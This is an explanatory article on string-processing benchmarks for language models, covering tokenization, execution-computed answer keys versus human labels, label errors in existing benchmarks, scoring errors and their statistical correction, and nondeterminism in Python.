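# Execution-verified answers in string-processing benchmarks: why they are more reliable than labels, and where they fall short

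## String-processing benchmarks and how running code supplies their answers

In computing, a string is a sequence of characters: a word, a password, a line in a file, a whole document. String processing means inspecting and changing such sequences, for instance by counting characters, finding them, cutting pieces out or putting them in a different order. A short program does this without error. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often make mistakes when they have to do it without tools, and researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to measure how often. Typical tasks look like this, with a one-line solution to each in the programming language Python:

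| Task | Python code | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many times does "e" occur in "cheesecake"? | `"cheesecake".count("e")` | 4 |
| Write "lantern" backwards. | `"lantern"[::-1]` | nretnal |
| Replace every "a" in "banana" with "o". | `"banana".replace("a", "o")` | bonono |
| Give the characters of "notebook" from position 2 up to but not including position 5, counting from 0. | `"notebook"[2:5]` | teb |

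The middle column sets these benchmarks apart. In most subjects somebody has to judge the right answer, but here the designer can run the code and record its output. These answers should be more reliable than ones people work out themselves, because people get tired and skip letters. How far that holds depends partly on whether the English question asks for what the code computes and whether the grading recognises a correct reply. Even then, a correct reply may not demonstrate the ability that the designers wanted to measure.

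### What a benchmark item consists of

Each item has a question, such as the one about "cheesecake", and a reference answer, called the answer key. The model's reply may be just "4" or a paragraph that contains it. A procedure called the scorer extracts the answer from the reply and compares it with the key. Accuracy is the share of items on which the scorer accepts the answer.

An answer key is either a label, which a person or a model supplies by judgement, or a computed key, which is the output of a program that the designers ran on the question's input. Computed keys are also called execution-verified ground truth. Both kinds work with the same scorers. The most common scoring rule for string tasks is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it equals the key character for character. If the task is to reverse "lantern", exact match accepts "nretnal" and gives no partial credit for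 "nretnla".

Scorers also make mistakes. A false rejection is a right answer marked wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong answer marked right. Low accuracy can therefore have causes other than a weak model.

### Tokens and single characters

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, chunks that are often several characters long, and replaces each chunk with a number from a fixed list. The model works on those numbers, and the number for the chunk "cl" does not record that it stands for a c and then an l. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of practical string tasks, explains that models have to infer the characters inside a token from statistical patterns in their training text.

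*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) records that Google's open model Gemma 4, when asked how many characters "undeclared" has, answered eleven. The tokenizer cuts the word into "unde", "cl" and "ared", so the model receives three numbers. To answer correctly, it must have learned how long each chunk is (four, two and four letters) and add the lengths to get ten. A person can count the letters, and so can a Python program, because it works on the characters rather than the tokens.

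### The StringLLM method

In *StringLLM*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) presented a method for producing string questions in bulk and used it to build a collection called StringBench. The method starts with code and adds the English wording afterwards.

The researchers started with 49 atomic tasks, each a single operation, which they took from Python's string functions or wrote by hand. Because real string work usually chains several operations together, they also had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, write programs that combine operations. This produced 1,462 composite tasks, for a total of 1,511.

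GPT-4o then turned a task's program into a question template, an English sentence with a gap for the string. For example, if a program reversed a string, converted it to capitals and returned the first three characters, the template could be "Reverse the string [gap], put it in capitals and give the first three characters."

StringBench has three datasets, each with a different kind of input string: multilingual text, hashes, and random strings. A hash is a meaningless run of letters and digits that a hash function computes from a piece of data. Ordinary words are somewhat easier for a model because its training data may include them spelled out or discussed, whereas that data is very unlikely to include a particular hash.

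Finally, the researchers ran each task's code on the string in the question and stored the output as the answer key. The illustrative program above returns "NRE" for "lantern" and "C70" for "9f3ab07c". They removed duplicates and code that crashed.

The main attraction of this arrangement is that new questions take little work to produce. Once a program and its template exist, a new question needs only a new string, and running the program gives the answer in a fraction of a second. Anyone who doubts an answer can run the code again. If questions leak into models' training data, the designers can replace the strings and keep everything else.

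The process still depends on human or model judgement. Somebody chose the atomic tasks, and GPT-4o wrote both the composite programs and the sentences that describe them. Only the last step, running the program on a string to get the key, is pure computation. The check for crashes catches programs that fail to run, but not programs that run and compute something other than what their templates ask for. In such a question–program mismatch, the key correctly records the program's output, but that output is not the answer, or not the only answer, to the question as worded.

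Wang and colleagues tested models on StringBench in 2024. When the prompt simply posed the question, GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy of the models, at 45.31%, but people did better. The researchers also tried two other styles of prompt: chain of thought, in which the model writes out steps before its answer, and program of thought, in which it answers by writing code. Further training on string tasks improved the models considerably. The 45.31% figure is now historical, since it comes from a generation of models that did not, by default, work through a problem before replying.

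### CharBench and its four tasks

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) is narrower than StringBench but very large, with four tasks, all on single words or word-like strings. It draws 175,000 strings from MiniPile, a general text collection, and balances them across lengths from four to ten characters. Each task corresponds to a simple Python function, so the answer key again comes from code.

The seven models tested, mostly from 2024, included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and three open models from Meta and Mistral. Accuracy averaged 50.3% across all tasks and models.

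| Task | Example and key | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given character | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different characters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first occurrence | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last occurrence | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The famous question of how many r's are in "strawberry" belongs to the first row, which is the easiest. Models did much worse at identifying a character's position.

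Two details of Uzan and Pinter's prompt affect how to interpret these numbers. First, it states conventions that a question might leave unstated. Position questions include an instruction to count from 0, without which a person would probably put the first "e" of "cheese" at position 3, and the prompt specifies that capital and lowercase letters are different characters. Second, it tells the model to reply with only the final number. This makes scoring easy but leaves the model no room to spell the word out, so the 50.3% measures what these models could do without that step.

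### How much of the difficulty comes from tokens

Uzan and Pinter built CharBench to test the common view that tokenization causes models' errors on such tasks, and their results support it only in part. When GPT-4o counted a given character, the number of tokens in the word had almost no correlation with correctness (0.009, on a scale from −1 to 1). The true count had a stronger correlation, at −0.34, meaning the model was wrong more often when there were more occurrences to count. On finding the first occurrence, the strongest factor was the length of the token that contained the target character, at −0.245. None of these correlations is large, but long tokens seem to obscure a letter's position more than its count.

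Larni and colleagues make a stronger case that long tokens hurt performance, by comparing English words with random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers pack common English sequences into long chunks, so English had about 3.2 characters per token in their tests, while random letters had about 1.9. If familiarity mattered most, models should do better on English. Of 197 comparisons between the two kinds of input, 25 showed a statistically significant gap, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Because the lengths match in nearly all the tasks, this is decent evidence, though most comparisons showed no significant gap.

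Their other piece of evidence does not separate the effect of token count from the effect of word length. When models had to give the length of an English word without thinking first, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. But words with more tokens are also longer, and CharBench accuracy falls with word length on every task.

A more direct test is to remove the tokens. Computers store text as bytes, one for each ordinary English letter, and some models read bytes instead of tokens. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes how a 27-billion-parameter model was converted from tokens to bytes. On CUTE, an older set of 14 English character-level and word-level tasks, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 84.0% when both versions answered directly. The original token-based model reached 89.4% when allowed to think first, though on a smaller sample of the questions,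 and with thinking on, the byte version led by less than two points. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) also found that recent byte-level models still fail to manipulate characters perfectly. Designs that group bytes into word-sized units partway through were the worst affected, and this grouping partly brings back the original problem.

Tokens are a handicap, but a model can largely work around them on short words if it has space to write the letters out.

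### Where models stand in 2026

The clearest recent evidence on letter counting comes from a study of AI shopping agents, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026). Before relying on the models' reasoning setting in their main experiment, the researchers wanted to confirm that it had an effect. They gave six commercial models five counting questions without tools, asking each question 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with reasoning on high, for 6,000 calls in all. One question was the familiar count of r's in "raspberry", and another asked about a letter that the word does not contain. The other three used invented words such as "waspbewwy", so no model could know the answers from memory.

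Overall accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning. The average hides very different models:

| Model | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 failed to count the three w's in "waspbewwy" in all 100 attempts without reasoning, and succeeded in all 100 with it. The two Claude models did not need reasoning turned on because they usually spelled the word out in their visible replies. With reasoning off, Claude Haiku did so letter by letter in every reply, and Claude Sonnet did so in 87% of them. GPT-5.4-mini almost never did. "Reasoning off" evidently means different things for different companies' models, and the 80.3% depends heavily on which models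 the researchers included.

Five questions are a small sample, even when each is repeated many times, but a much larger set gives similar results. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) ran CharBench on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model scored 38.6% when it had to answer directly and 98.0% with chain of thought. Counting and locating letters in short words is nearly solved for any model that is allowed to write out its steps, even a small one.

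Models can do much worse on longer strings. Larni and colleagues asked for the characters between two given positions in a text of 200 to 500 words, the same operation as the "notebook" example above but on a string of some 2,000 characters or more. The best of their eight open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, got 6.75% right when the prompt included four worked examples, and none of the others got more than 0.5%. All eight had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result does not carry over to the largest models. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 reconstructed a text from a log of keystrokes correctly 100% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-4. On encoding and decoding Morse and Caesar ciphers, GPT-5 reached only 40% by exact match. One slip in a long answer is enough to fail the item, and its cipher answers were very close to the key, with an average similarity of 0.96 on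 a scale where 1 means identical. GPT-5 used roughly 10,000 tokens per cipher question, against about 550 for GPT-4.

Zhang and colleagues provide StringBench scores from September 2026, again for small models. With their built-in thinking mode off, Qwen3-4B scored 13.6% and Qwen3-8B scored 26.2%. The researchers then trained the models on reasoning examples they had made from competitive programming problems, with the steps taken from records of real program runs. None of the StringBench questions were in the training material. Qwen3-8B rose to 39.5%, still below GPT-4o's 2024 score, although the test conditions differed.

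The third model in that study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, always reasons before it answers. It scored 89.2% on CharBench and 14.0% on StringBench. Some of that gap must come from harder tasks, since StringBench includes chains of several operations and answers that are whole strings instead of single numbers. A limit of 4,096 tokens per reply may also have cut some of the reasoning short. It can't be determined from the accuracy figure how much of the rest is due to the model and how much to the questions and the scoring.

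## What goes wrong when people supply the answers

In label-based evaluation, people called annotators supply the answer key, so accuracy measures how often a model agrees with them. It measures correctness only to the extent that the annotators were correct. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, argue that researchers could reasonably ignore this difference while models made far more mistakes than annotators did. Once models answer nine questions in ten correctly, faulty labels can account for much of the remaining measured error.

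### Four faults

Annotators can make mistakes even on questions they know how to answer. DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, has a question about how many days passed between the end of a battle on September 29 and some executions on October 10. The label is 12, but the correct answer is 11. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues found this error while cleaning up fifteen popular benchmarks (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025).

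An ambiguous item is one that careful readers can interpret in more than one way. In one item from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, two people catch starfish, sea horses and clownfish, and the question is how many fish they caught. The label is 32, which includes 15 starfish, but a reader who knows that starfish are not fish will answer 17.

Annotators may also disagree with each other, so that similar items get opposite labels. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) found in *RePOPE* that the labels in MSCOCO, a large image collection, are inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a bear, probably because the original annotators had different definitions in mind.

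Finally, a question may have several valid answers when the key records only one. HotpotQA, another reading benchmark, has a question about which film actress a certain French voice artist dubs. The label is "Salma Hayek Pinault", so a strict scorer rejects "Salma Hayek". Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had GPT-5 Pro look for every valid answer to each problem in a large maths set, and the key was incomplete for 9.0% of the problems.

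These faults need different repairs. A new label fixes a slip, and a list of accepted answers fixes the "Salma Hayek" case. The starfish question needs rewriting or removal, and the teddy bear case needs a definition that all the annotators share.

### Bad questions outnumber wrong labels

Vendrow and colleagues gave each question in their samples to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They corrected the label if it was wrong and removed the question if it was badly written. Of the 3,062 questions sampled from the fourteen text benchmarks (out of fifteen benchmarks), they removed 310 and corrected the labels of only 26. For reading comprehension, they did not count a label as wrong merely because it left out another valid answer. Both figures are lower bounds, since a fault goes unnoticed if every model agrees with the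 label.

The effect of the clean-up on scores varied widely between benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, the average model appeared to make 18.8 errors before the clean-up and 4.3 after it, so faults in the benchmark accounted for 77% of the apparent errors. The figure was 48% for GSM8K and 10% for a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. These are averages over all the models, so they do not show whether the models' ranking changed.

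Three of the fourteen benchmarks were sets of logic puzzles generated by programs. Vendrow and colleagues found no wrong labels among the 600 puzzles they sampled, but they removed nine questions about counting objects because of how they were written. The comparison is loose because the puzzles also differ from the other benchmarks in subject, but the result fits the expectation that generating answers with a program prevents careless labeling errors without fixing badly worded questions.

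### When faulty labels change the ranking

Neuhaus and Hein show how wrong labels can distort comparisons between models by hurting some models more than others. They studied POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture. It has 500 images from MSCOCO, and every question has the form "Is there a dog in the image?" Two people re-labelled all the images by consensus. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. For example, a scooter had been labelled as a motorcycle, and some parsley as broccoli.

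Because the faults were mostly in the "yes" labels, the original key favoured models that say "yes" readily. If a label wrongly records a motorcycle, a model that mistakes a scooter for one is marked right, while a more careful model is marked wrong. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and ranked 17 models again by F1, a score that combines the share of present objects a model reports with the share of its reports that are right.

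| Model | Share of "yes" replies on POPE | Rank, original labels | Rank, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 4 | 12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 7 | 16 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 | 4 |

InternVL2.5-78B appeared to miss 254 objects, but correcting the answer key reduced that number to about 78. Less than five points separated first and last place in the original scores, so a modest number of label changes could reorder the whole list.

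An earlier study, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), checked the labels in four datasets that test whether one text is factually consistent with another, such as a summary with its article. The researchers had four language models label 640 examples. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing either answer. The original label was wrong in 21.2% of the dialogue examples, 16.9% of the summaries, 8.1% of the fact-checking examples and 6.2% of the paraphrases. With the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine models, and DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, fell from second to eighth.

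The researchers had trained two of the models in that comparison, including DeBERTa-v3, on other examples from the same datasets. Only these two models' scores went down. The models had probably learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

Nahum and colleagues re-examined only the labels that the models disputed, so corrections could only move the answer key towards the models' answers, which favours the models somewhat. Neuhaus and Hein avoided this bias by re-labelling every image in POPE, so their study is cleaner evidence that faulty labels alter rankings.

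### Copied errors

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used models to look for label errors on a much larger scale. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Normally, more capable models are more likely to match the answer key. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each item, one assuming that an arbitrarily strong model would always match the key and the other assuming that it never would. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted the answers better.

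Land and Bikel flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, which they used as a judge, rated 81% of these as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. These percentages are estimates because the judge is itself a language model, and strong models sometimes converge on the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason for someone to review the item.

The results of such an audit also depend on its criteria. It flagged only five of 1,317 GSM8K problems in a multiple-choice version, whereas Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected 27 of the 300 they sampled. The audit will miss an ambiguous problem if strong models interpret it the same way as the annotator, and the answer options may make the intended reading clear.

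Land and Bikel inspected flagged items by hand and found that some errors had been copied unchanged from GSM8K and other older sources. Labelling is expensive, so designers often build new benchmarks from old ones. Other faulty labels came from mechanical rules. A response could be labelled better because it met a formatting requirement, even though the rejected response was closer to what the user wanted.

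Models can copy errors too. Reward models rate replies so that developers can train other models on the ratings. One that ranked high on a public leaderboard agreed with the flagged labels on preference questions 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel could not determine whether the labels were in its training data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

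*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an extreme case, a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories. About 10.5% of its labels are wrong, so a model that always named the right category would score roughly 89.5%. A model that scores 98.8% must be reproducing most of the wrong labels. It could have learned some of them from the training data, which contains near-duplicates of about 35% of the test pages.

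### People and programs on the same string tasks

Wang and colleagues call StringBench's computed answer key a "definitive reference", in contrast to datasets with inconsistent or ambiguous labels. They also asked people to do the tasks in the test set, either by hand or by writing Python code, and compared their answers with the computed key, which gives evidence of what a hand-made key would have looked like.

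| How people worked | Multilingual text | Hashes | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.27% | 95.74% | 93.55% | 77.19% |
| Writing Python | 98.12% | 97.99% | 98.61% | 98.24% |

The multilingual strings come from a collection covering 200 languages, and Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to the annotators' trouble with unfamiliar scripts. Someone who does not read Arabic may be unable to tell where one character ends and the next begins. Native readers would surely do better, so 42.27% is a poor measure of how well people process strings in general. But a designer making an answer key by hand would need annotators for all those languages, while the same line of Python works on any of them.

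Hashes and random strings are a fairer test, because the annotators could at least recognise the characters. If the computed answers are right, an answer key made by one person working by hand would be wrong on about one in 23 hash questions and one in 16 random-string questions. A model that made no mistakes would score about 96% and 94% against that key. These error rates would be tolerable for telling a weak model from a strong one, but not for comparing two models that both score above 95%.

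However, the study assumes that the computed key is right, and a person can differ from it without making a mistake. One StringBench question asks for the index of the first "dc" in a hash that begins "c11c8a595476dc". The key is 12, because Python counts from 0. The question does not mention this convention, so someone who counts from 1 will find the same two letters but answer 13.

Comparing people who wrote code with people who worked by hand helps separate slips from differences in convention. Python does not skip letters, but the answers from people who used it still differed from the key on just under 2% of questions. Some of these differences must be bugs, and others may be questions that people understood differently from the designers. Working by hand lowered agreement by a further 2.3 percentage points on hashes and 5.1 on random strings, which is a better estimate of how often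 people slip. Even this may be too high, since people who write Python are more likely to count from 0. Wang and colleagues do not report how many annotators took part or how the disagreements divide between slips and conventions.

### What careful labelling can achieve

For many subjects, a program cannot compute the answer key. No program can determine, for example, whether a summary is faithful to its article. Benchmark designers in these fields have to rely on labels, and some ways of labelling are much better than others. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, crowd workers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict. The two experts agreed on 75.7% of the disputed examples at first and on 93.2% after discussing them.

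Philippov and colleagues took even more care in correcting their benchmark, which tests whether models can identify the dictionary sense of a word in a given sentence. Other researchers had already corrected it once. A panel of models flagged 363 of the 4,917 items as suspicious, and three professional lexicographers judged each of these independently, without knowing the existing label. A new label needed support from at least two lexicographers. Philippov's team changed 211 labels and removed 56 items because at least two lexicographers could find no suitable answer or all three chose different senses. On the corrected benchmark, the best model scored 95.6%, and the three leading model families were too close to rank. As in the study by Nahum and colleagues, models chose which labels were reviewed, so the corrections may favour them.

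Even these experts often disagreed. Their agreement on the hard items was 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was partly because the dictionary lists "despite that" and "by contrast" as separate senses of "however". Agreement rose when the researchers merged such neighbouring senses.

Relabelling can also introduce new errors, though it removes many more. Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels for 100 maths questions with those from an earlier correction of the same benchmark by 14 experts. The labels matched on 99 questions, and on the other an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

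Using models to check labels works less well when the question is a matter of taste. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. Three leading models judged whether the suspect labels were wrong, and all three agreed on only 48% of the pairs. One model confirmed 191 errors in the test set, but all three confirmed only 38 of them.

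Careful hand labelling should work much better for string tasks because they have clear right answers. If three people answer every hash question independently, and each is wrong 4.26% of the time, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, a majority vote will be wrong on only about 0.5% of questions. For random strings the figure is about 1.2%. But the vote removes only mistakes that people make independently, so if all three count from 1, the majority will still give 13 where the key has 12. Three answers to each of StringBench's 61,761 questions would also mean working out more than 185,000 answers by hand.

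## The case for computed answers, premise by premise

Computing the answer key saves designers from answering thousands of questions by hand and avoids the mistakes people make doing so. But a key without mistakes can still produce misleading scores, so measurement researchers distinguish reliability from validity. A benchmark is reliable if the same reply always gets the same mark, and valid if the mark measures what the designers intended. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that combine people and AI, notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid.

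One StringBench question asks for the position of the first "dc" in a hash. The key is 12, counting from 0, but a model that counts from 1 will answer 13. Exact match will reject 13 every time, on any computer, so the item is reliable. But a model that answers 13 may have found the right two letters, so the item is not a valid test of locating text in a string, if that is what the designers wanted to measure.

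*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which examines language models as graders, explains that random errors vary between repetitions and make a test less reliable, while systematic errors go the same way every time and make it less valid. Running a program removes most random errors from the answer key, but if the program is wrong, it will repeat its mistake on every question that uses it.

Other people can reproduce a computed answer key. Two teams who run the same program should get identical keys, but if they label a thousand hash questions by hand, they will make different mistakes and end up with different keys. Hand-made labels are still reliable in a narrow sense, because once they are fixed, a mechanical scorer treats the same reply the same way each time, even where the label is wrong.

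### Four premises

Anyone who takes a score based on a computed key as a measure of how well a model processes strings is relying on four premises:

1. The program gives one repeatable answer for each input.
2. That answer is the answer to the question as worded.
3. The scorer accepts all right replies and no wrong ones.
4. A right reply shows the ability that the designers wanted to test.

These premises can fail separately. Suppose the task is to reverse "lantern". The program returns "nretnal" on every run, and that is what the question asks for. A crude scorer could still reject "The answer is nretnal" because of the extra words. A model with access to Python could also answer correctly by running the same one-line program, even if it could not reverse the word without Python.

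Wang and colleagues call StringBench's answer key a "definitive reference". Running code supports one of the four premises behind that claim, that the answer is repeatable, but the other three need separate evidence.

To match questions to programs, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten templates for each program, rank them, and keep the best three. They justify trusting the model with code by citing its 90.2% score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This is weak support because HumanEval tests writing code from a description, whereas the templates required describing code, and the model still failed about one problem in ten. Ranking may not help much, since a model that misreads a program when writing the question could misread it again when comparing the candidates.

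Wang and colleagues also argue that replies should be scored by exact match because the answers are deterministic. But an answer can have other correct forms even if the program always prints the same one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic grading, give the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal but which a scorer that compares text would mark as different. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least some of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else.

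The premise about ability concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing being tested. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence of construct validity, and a perfect answer key cannot provide it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of the ability it is supposed to cover. For instance, a model could get full marks on CharBench's short words and still fail on a page of text. People use benchmarks to estimate what models can do, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that a reliable benchmark is only a means to that end.

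### Programs that give more than one answer

Most string functions return the same output for the same input. The exceptions are few, but a benchmark designer who does not know about them can easily include one.

Python's sets, which are collections with no duplicates and no fixed order, are a common cause of answer keys that change between runs. Suppose the question is "List the different characters in 'balloon'" and the designer computes the key with `list(set("balloon"))`. One run may return b, a, l, o, n and the next o, n, b, l, a. Python arranges a set partly by hashes, which are numbers it calculates from the items. According to Python's documentation, the hashes of strings include a random value that changes each time the program starts. Without it, attackers could predict the hashes and overload a website by sending it many strings with the same one, according to LWN, a news site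 about Linux and free software.

The designer can avoid the problem by sorting the characters or by fixing the random value with the PYTHONHASHSEED setting. Some tasks, such as CharBench's count of the different characters in a word, are safe anyway because the order doesn't affect the answer.

Programs that make random choices normally start from a number called a seed, so that the same seed produces the same choices. But setting the seed does not always make a program's output repeatable. The bug report *Random.seed does not affect string hash randomization leading to non-intuitive results* describes a program that sets the seed to 6, builds a set of 500 strings and picks one at random. The pick differs on every run because the seed does not control the order of the set.

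The same seed and program may also generate different questions in a newer version of Python. Python's documentation warns that most of its random-number methods may change between versions. Designers can prevent this problem by publishing the strings themselves.

A new version of Python can also change the answers. In Python 3.8, a change by Kingsley M made `str.capitalize` titlecase the first character instead of uppercasing it, which altered the result for characters that represent two letters. Given "ǆ", the function used to return "Ǆ" and now returns "ǅ". Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, also grows. It had no capital forms for modern Georgian letters until 2018, so Python 3.6 leaves a Georgian word unchanged when converting it to capitals, while later versions change every letter. A benchmark with strings in 200 languages, such as StringBench, is more exposed to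 these changes than one limited to English words.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) gives some idea of how often repeatability fails in practice. The study tests whether models can predict what a program will print, or what values its variables will have at a marked point called a checkpoint. Before testing any models, the researchers audited 320 programs from coding contests and dropped two (about 0.6%) because their output was not deterministic. String programs are mostly simpler, so they should be deterministic at least as often.

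A later audit corrected seven other cases in which the items identified the wrong checkpoint, and the researchers had to collect 69 of the models' predictions again. Rerunning a program would not reveal this kind of mistake, because the output can be the same every time and still be the answer to a different question.

Designers can test repeatability by running each program several times and comparing the outputs. They need to restart Python between runs, because the random value it uses in string hashes stays the same until the program ends. They should also record the Python version. StringBench's check for crashes would not detect an answer that changes from one run to the next. If such an answer gets into the key, the key contains only one of several equally good answers, and the scorer marks the others wrong.

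### How scoring errors change the score

Even with a repeatable program, the key and the scorer will sometimes treat a reply wrongly. A simple equation gives the effect on the score:

measured score = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Here p is the model's true accuracy. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of right replies that the scorer accepts, and specificity (Sp) is the share of wrong replies that it rejects. The first term of the sum therefore covers right replies that the scorer accepts, and the second covers wrong replies that it accepts.

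*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the "classical misclassification relationship". Statisticians have long used it to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade replies. It works equally well for a computed key with exact match.

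If a model is right 95% of the time, and its scorer accepts 97% of right replies and no wrong ones, the measured score is 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215, or about 92.2%. The model's apparent error rate rises from 5% to 7.85%, and more than a third of those apparent errors are correct replies that the scorer rejected. No model can score above 97% on this test.

Real scorers can be much worse. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but that these checkers accept on average only 86% to 93% of right answers. In one test on a well-known set of maths problems, a checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones, which would give a model that is 95% accurate a score of 85.1%. The 97% figure is only an illustration, but it is plausible for a string benchmark because most string answers have fewer equivalent forms than mathematical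 expressions do.

False rejections lower the scores of strong models the most, because those models give more correct replies, while false acceptances mostly help weak models. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that rejects 10% of correct replies and accepts 30% of wrong ones. It overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates the accuracy of any model above that. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would score 54%, and one with 95% would score 87%.

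If Se and Sp are known, the equation can be turned round to recover the true accuracy:

p = (measured score + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example with the 97% scorer, this gives 0.9215 ÷ 0.97 = 0.95. Somebody has to estimate Se and Sp by marking a sample of replies by hand. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with a grader as poor as theirs and a measured score of 30%, about 200 marked replies can be enough to estimate accuracy to within a range of ten percentage points. A better scorer needs a smaller sample, but a range close to that wide would be useless for comparing two models that are a point apart. The marking also brings back some of the human work that the computed key was supposed to replace.

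### How the wrong model can come first

If scoring has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, and the two add up to more than 1, scoring errors shrink the differences between models' scores without changing their order. The order can change when the errors affect some models more than others. In the POPE study, faulty labels favoured models that readily answered "yes". A string benchmark can also favour some models when a question leaves a convention unstated.

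Suppose 6% of the questions in a test depend on such a convention, for example whether to count from 0 or from 1. Model A is very accurate but uses a different convention from the answer key on these questions. Model B makes more mistakes but uses the same convention as the key. An answer counts toward true accuracy if it is right under either convention.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 98% | 94% |
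| Reads the 6% of questions as the key does | No | Yes |
| Right replies accepted (Se) | 94% | 100% |
| Measured score | 92.1% | 94% |

Model A gets credit only on the other 94% of the questions, where it is right 98% of the time, so its score is 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.921, and the less accurate model ranks above it. With these two models, the ranking reverses when the convention affects more than about 4.1% of the questions.

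Adding more questions from the same templates does not help. StringBench has about 41 questions per task, so a single bad program can make dozens of answers wrong. Human errors are more scattered, because miscounting one string does not affect the answers for the others.

### More questions and adjustable difficulty

Besides accuracy, the most obvious advantage of computed keys is the number of questions they make possible. Wang and colleagues tested models on more than 12,000 questions, a fifth of StringBench. For a model that scores 92.2%, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about half a percentage point either way, or somewhat more because questions from the same task resemble each other. With 30 questions, it would be nearly ten points. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often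 cannot tell whether a small gap between models is due to chance.

However, a large test can make a wrong score look precise, because more questions reduce random error but not systematic error. In the example of the 97% scorer, the true accuracy was 95%, well outside a margin of half a point around 92.2%.

Designers can also make a problem harder by lengthening the string or chaining more operations, and the program will still supply the answer. One program in the exact-output study goes through a string of zeros and ones a character at a time. When the researchers ran it on strings of five and 1,002 characters, the answers were 9 and 251,502. The longer string involves larger numbers as well as more steps, so a model that fails on it may have lost track of the steps or made a mistake with the numbers.

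### Fresh questions on demand

Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in models' training data, and a model may then do well because it has seen them before. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used computed answers to measure this effect in mathematics. They had GPT-5 turn each existing problem into a question template, a generator that picks suitable values, and a program that calculates the answer. For a problem in which Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, the template has gaps for the names and numbers, the generator picks numbers so that Alice does not give away more apples than she has, and the program subtracts.

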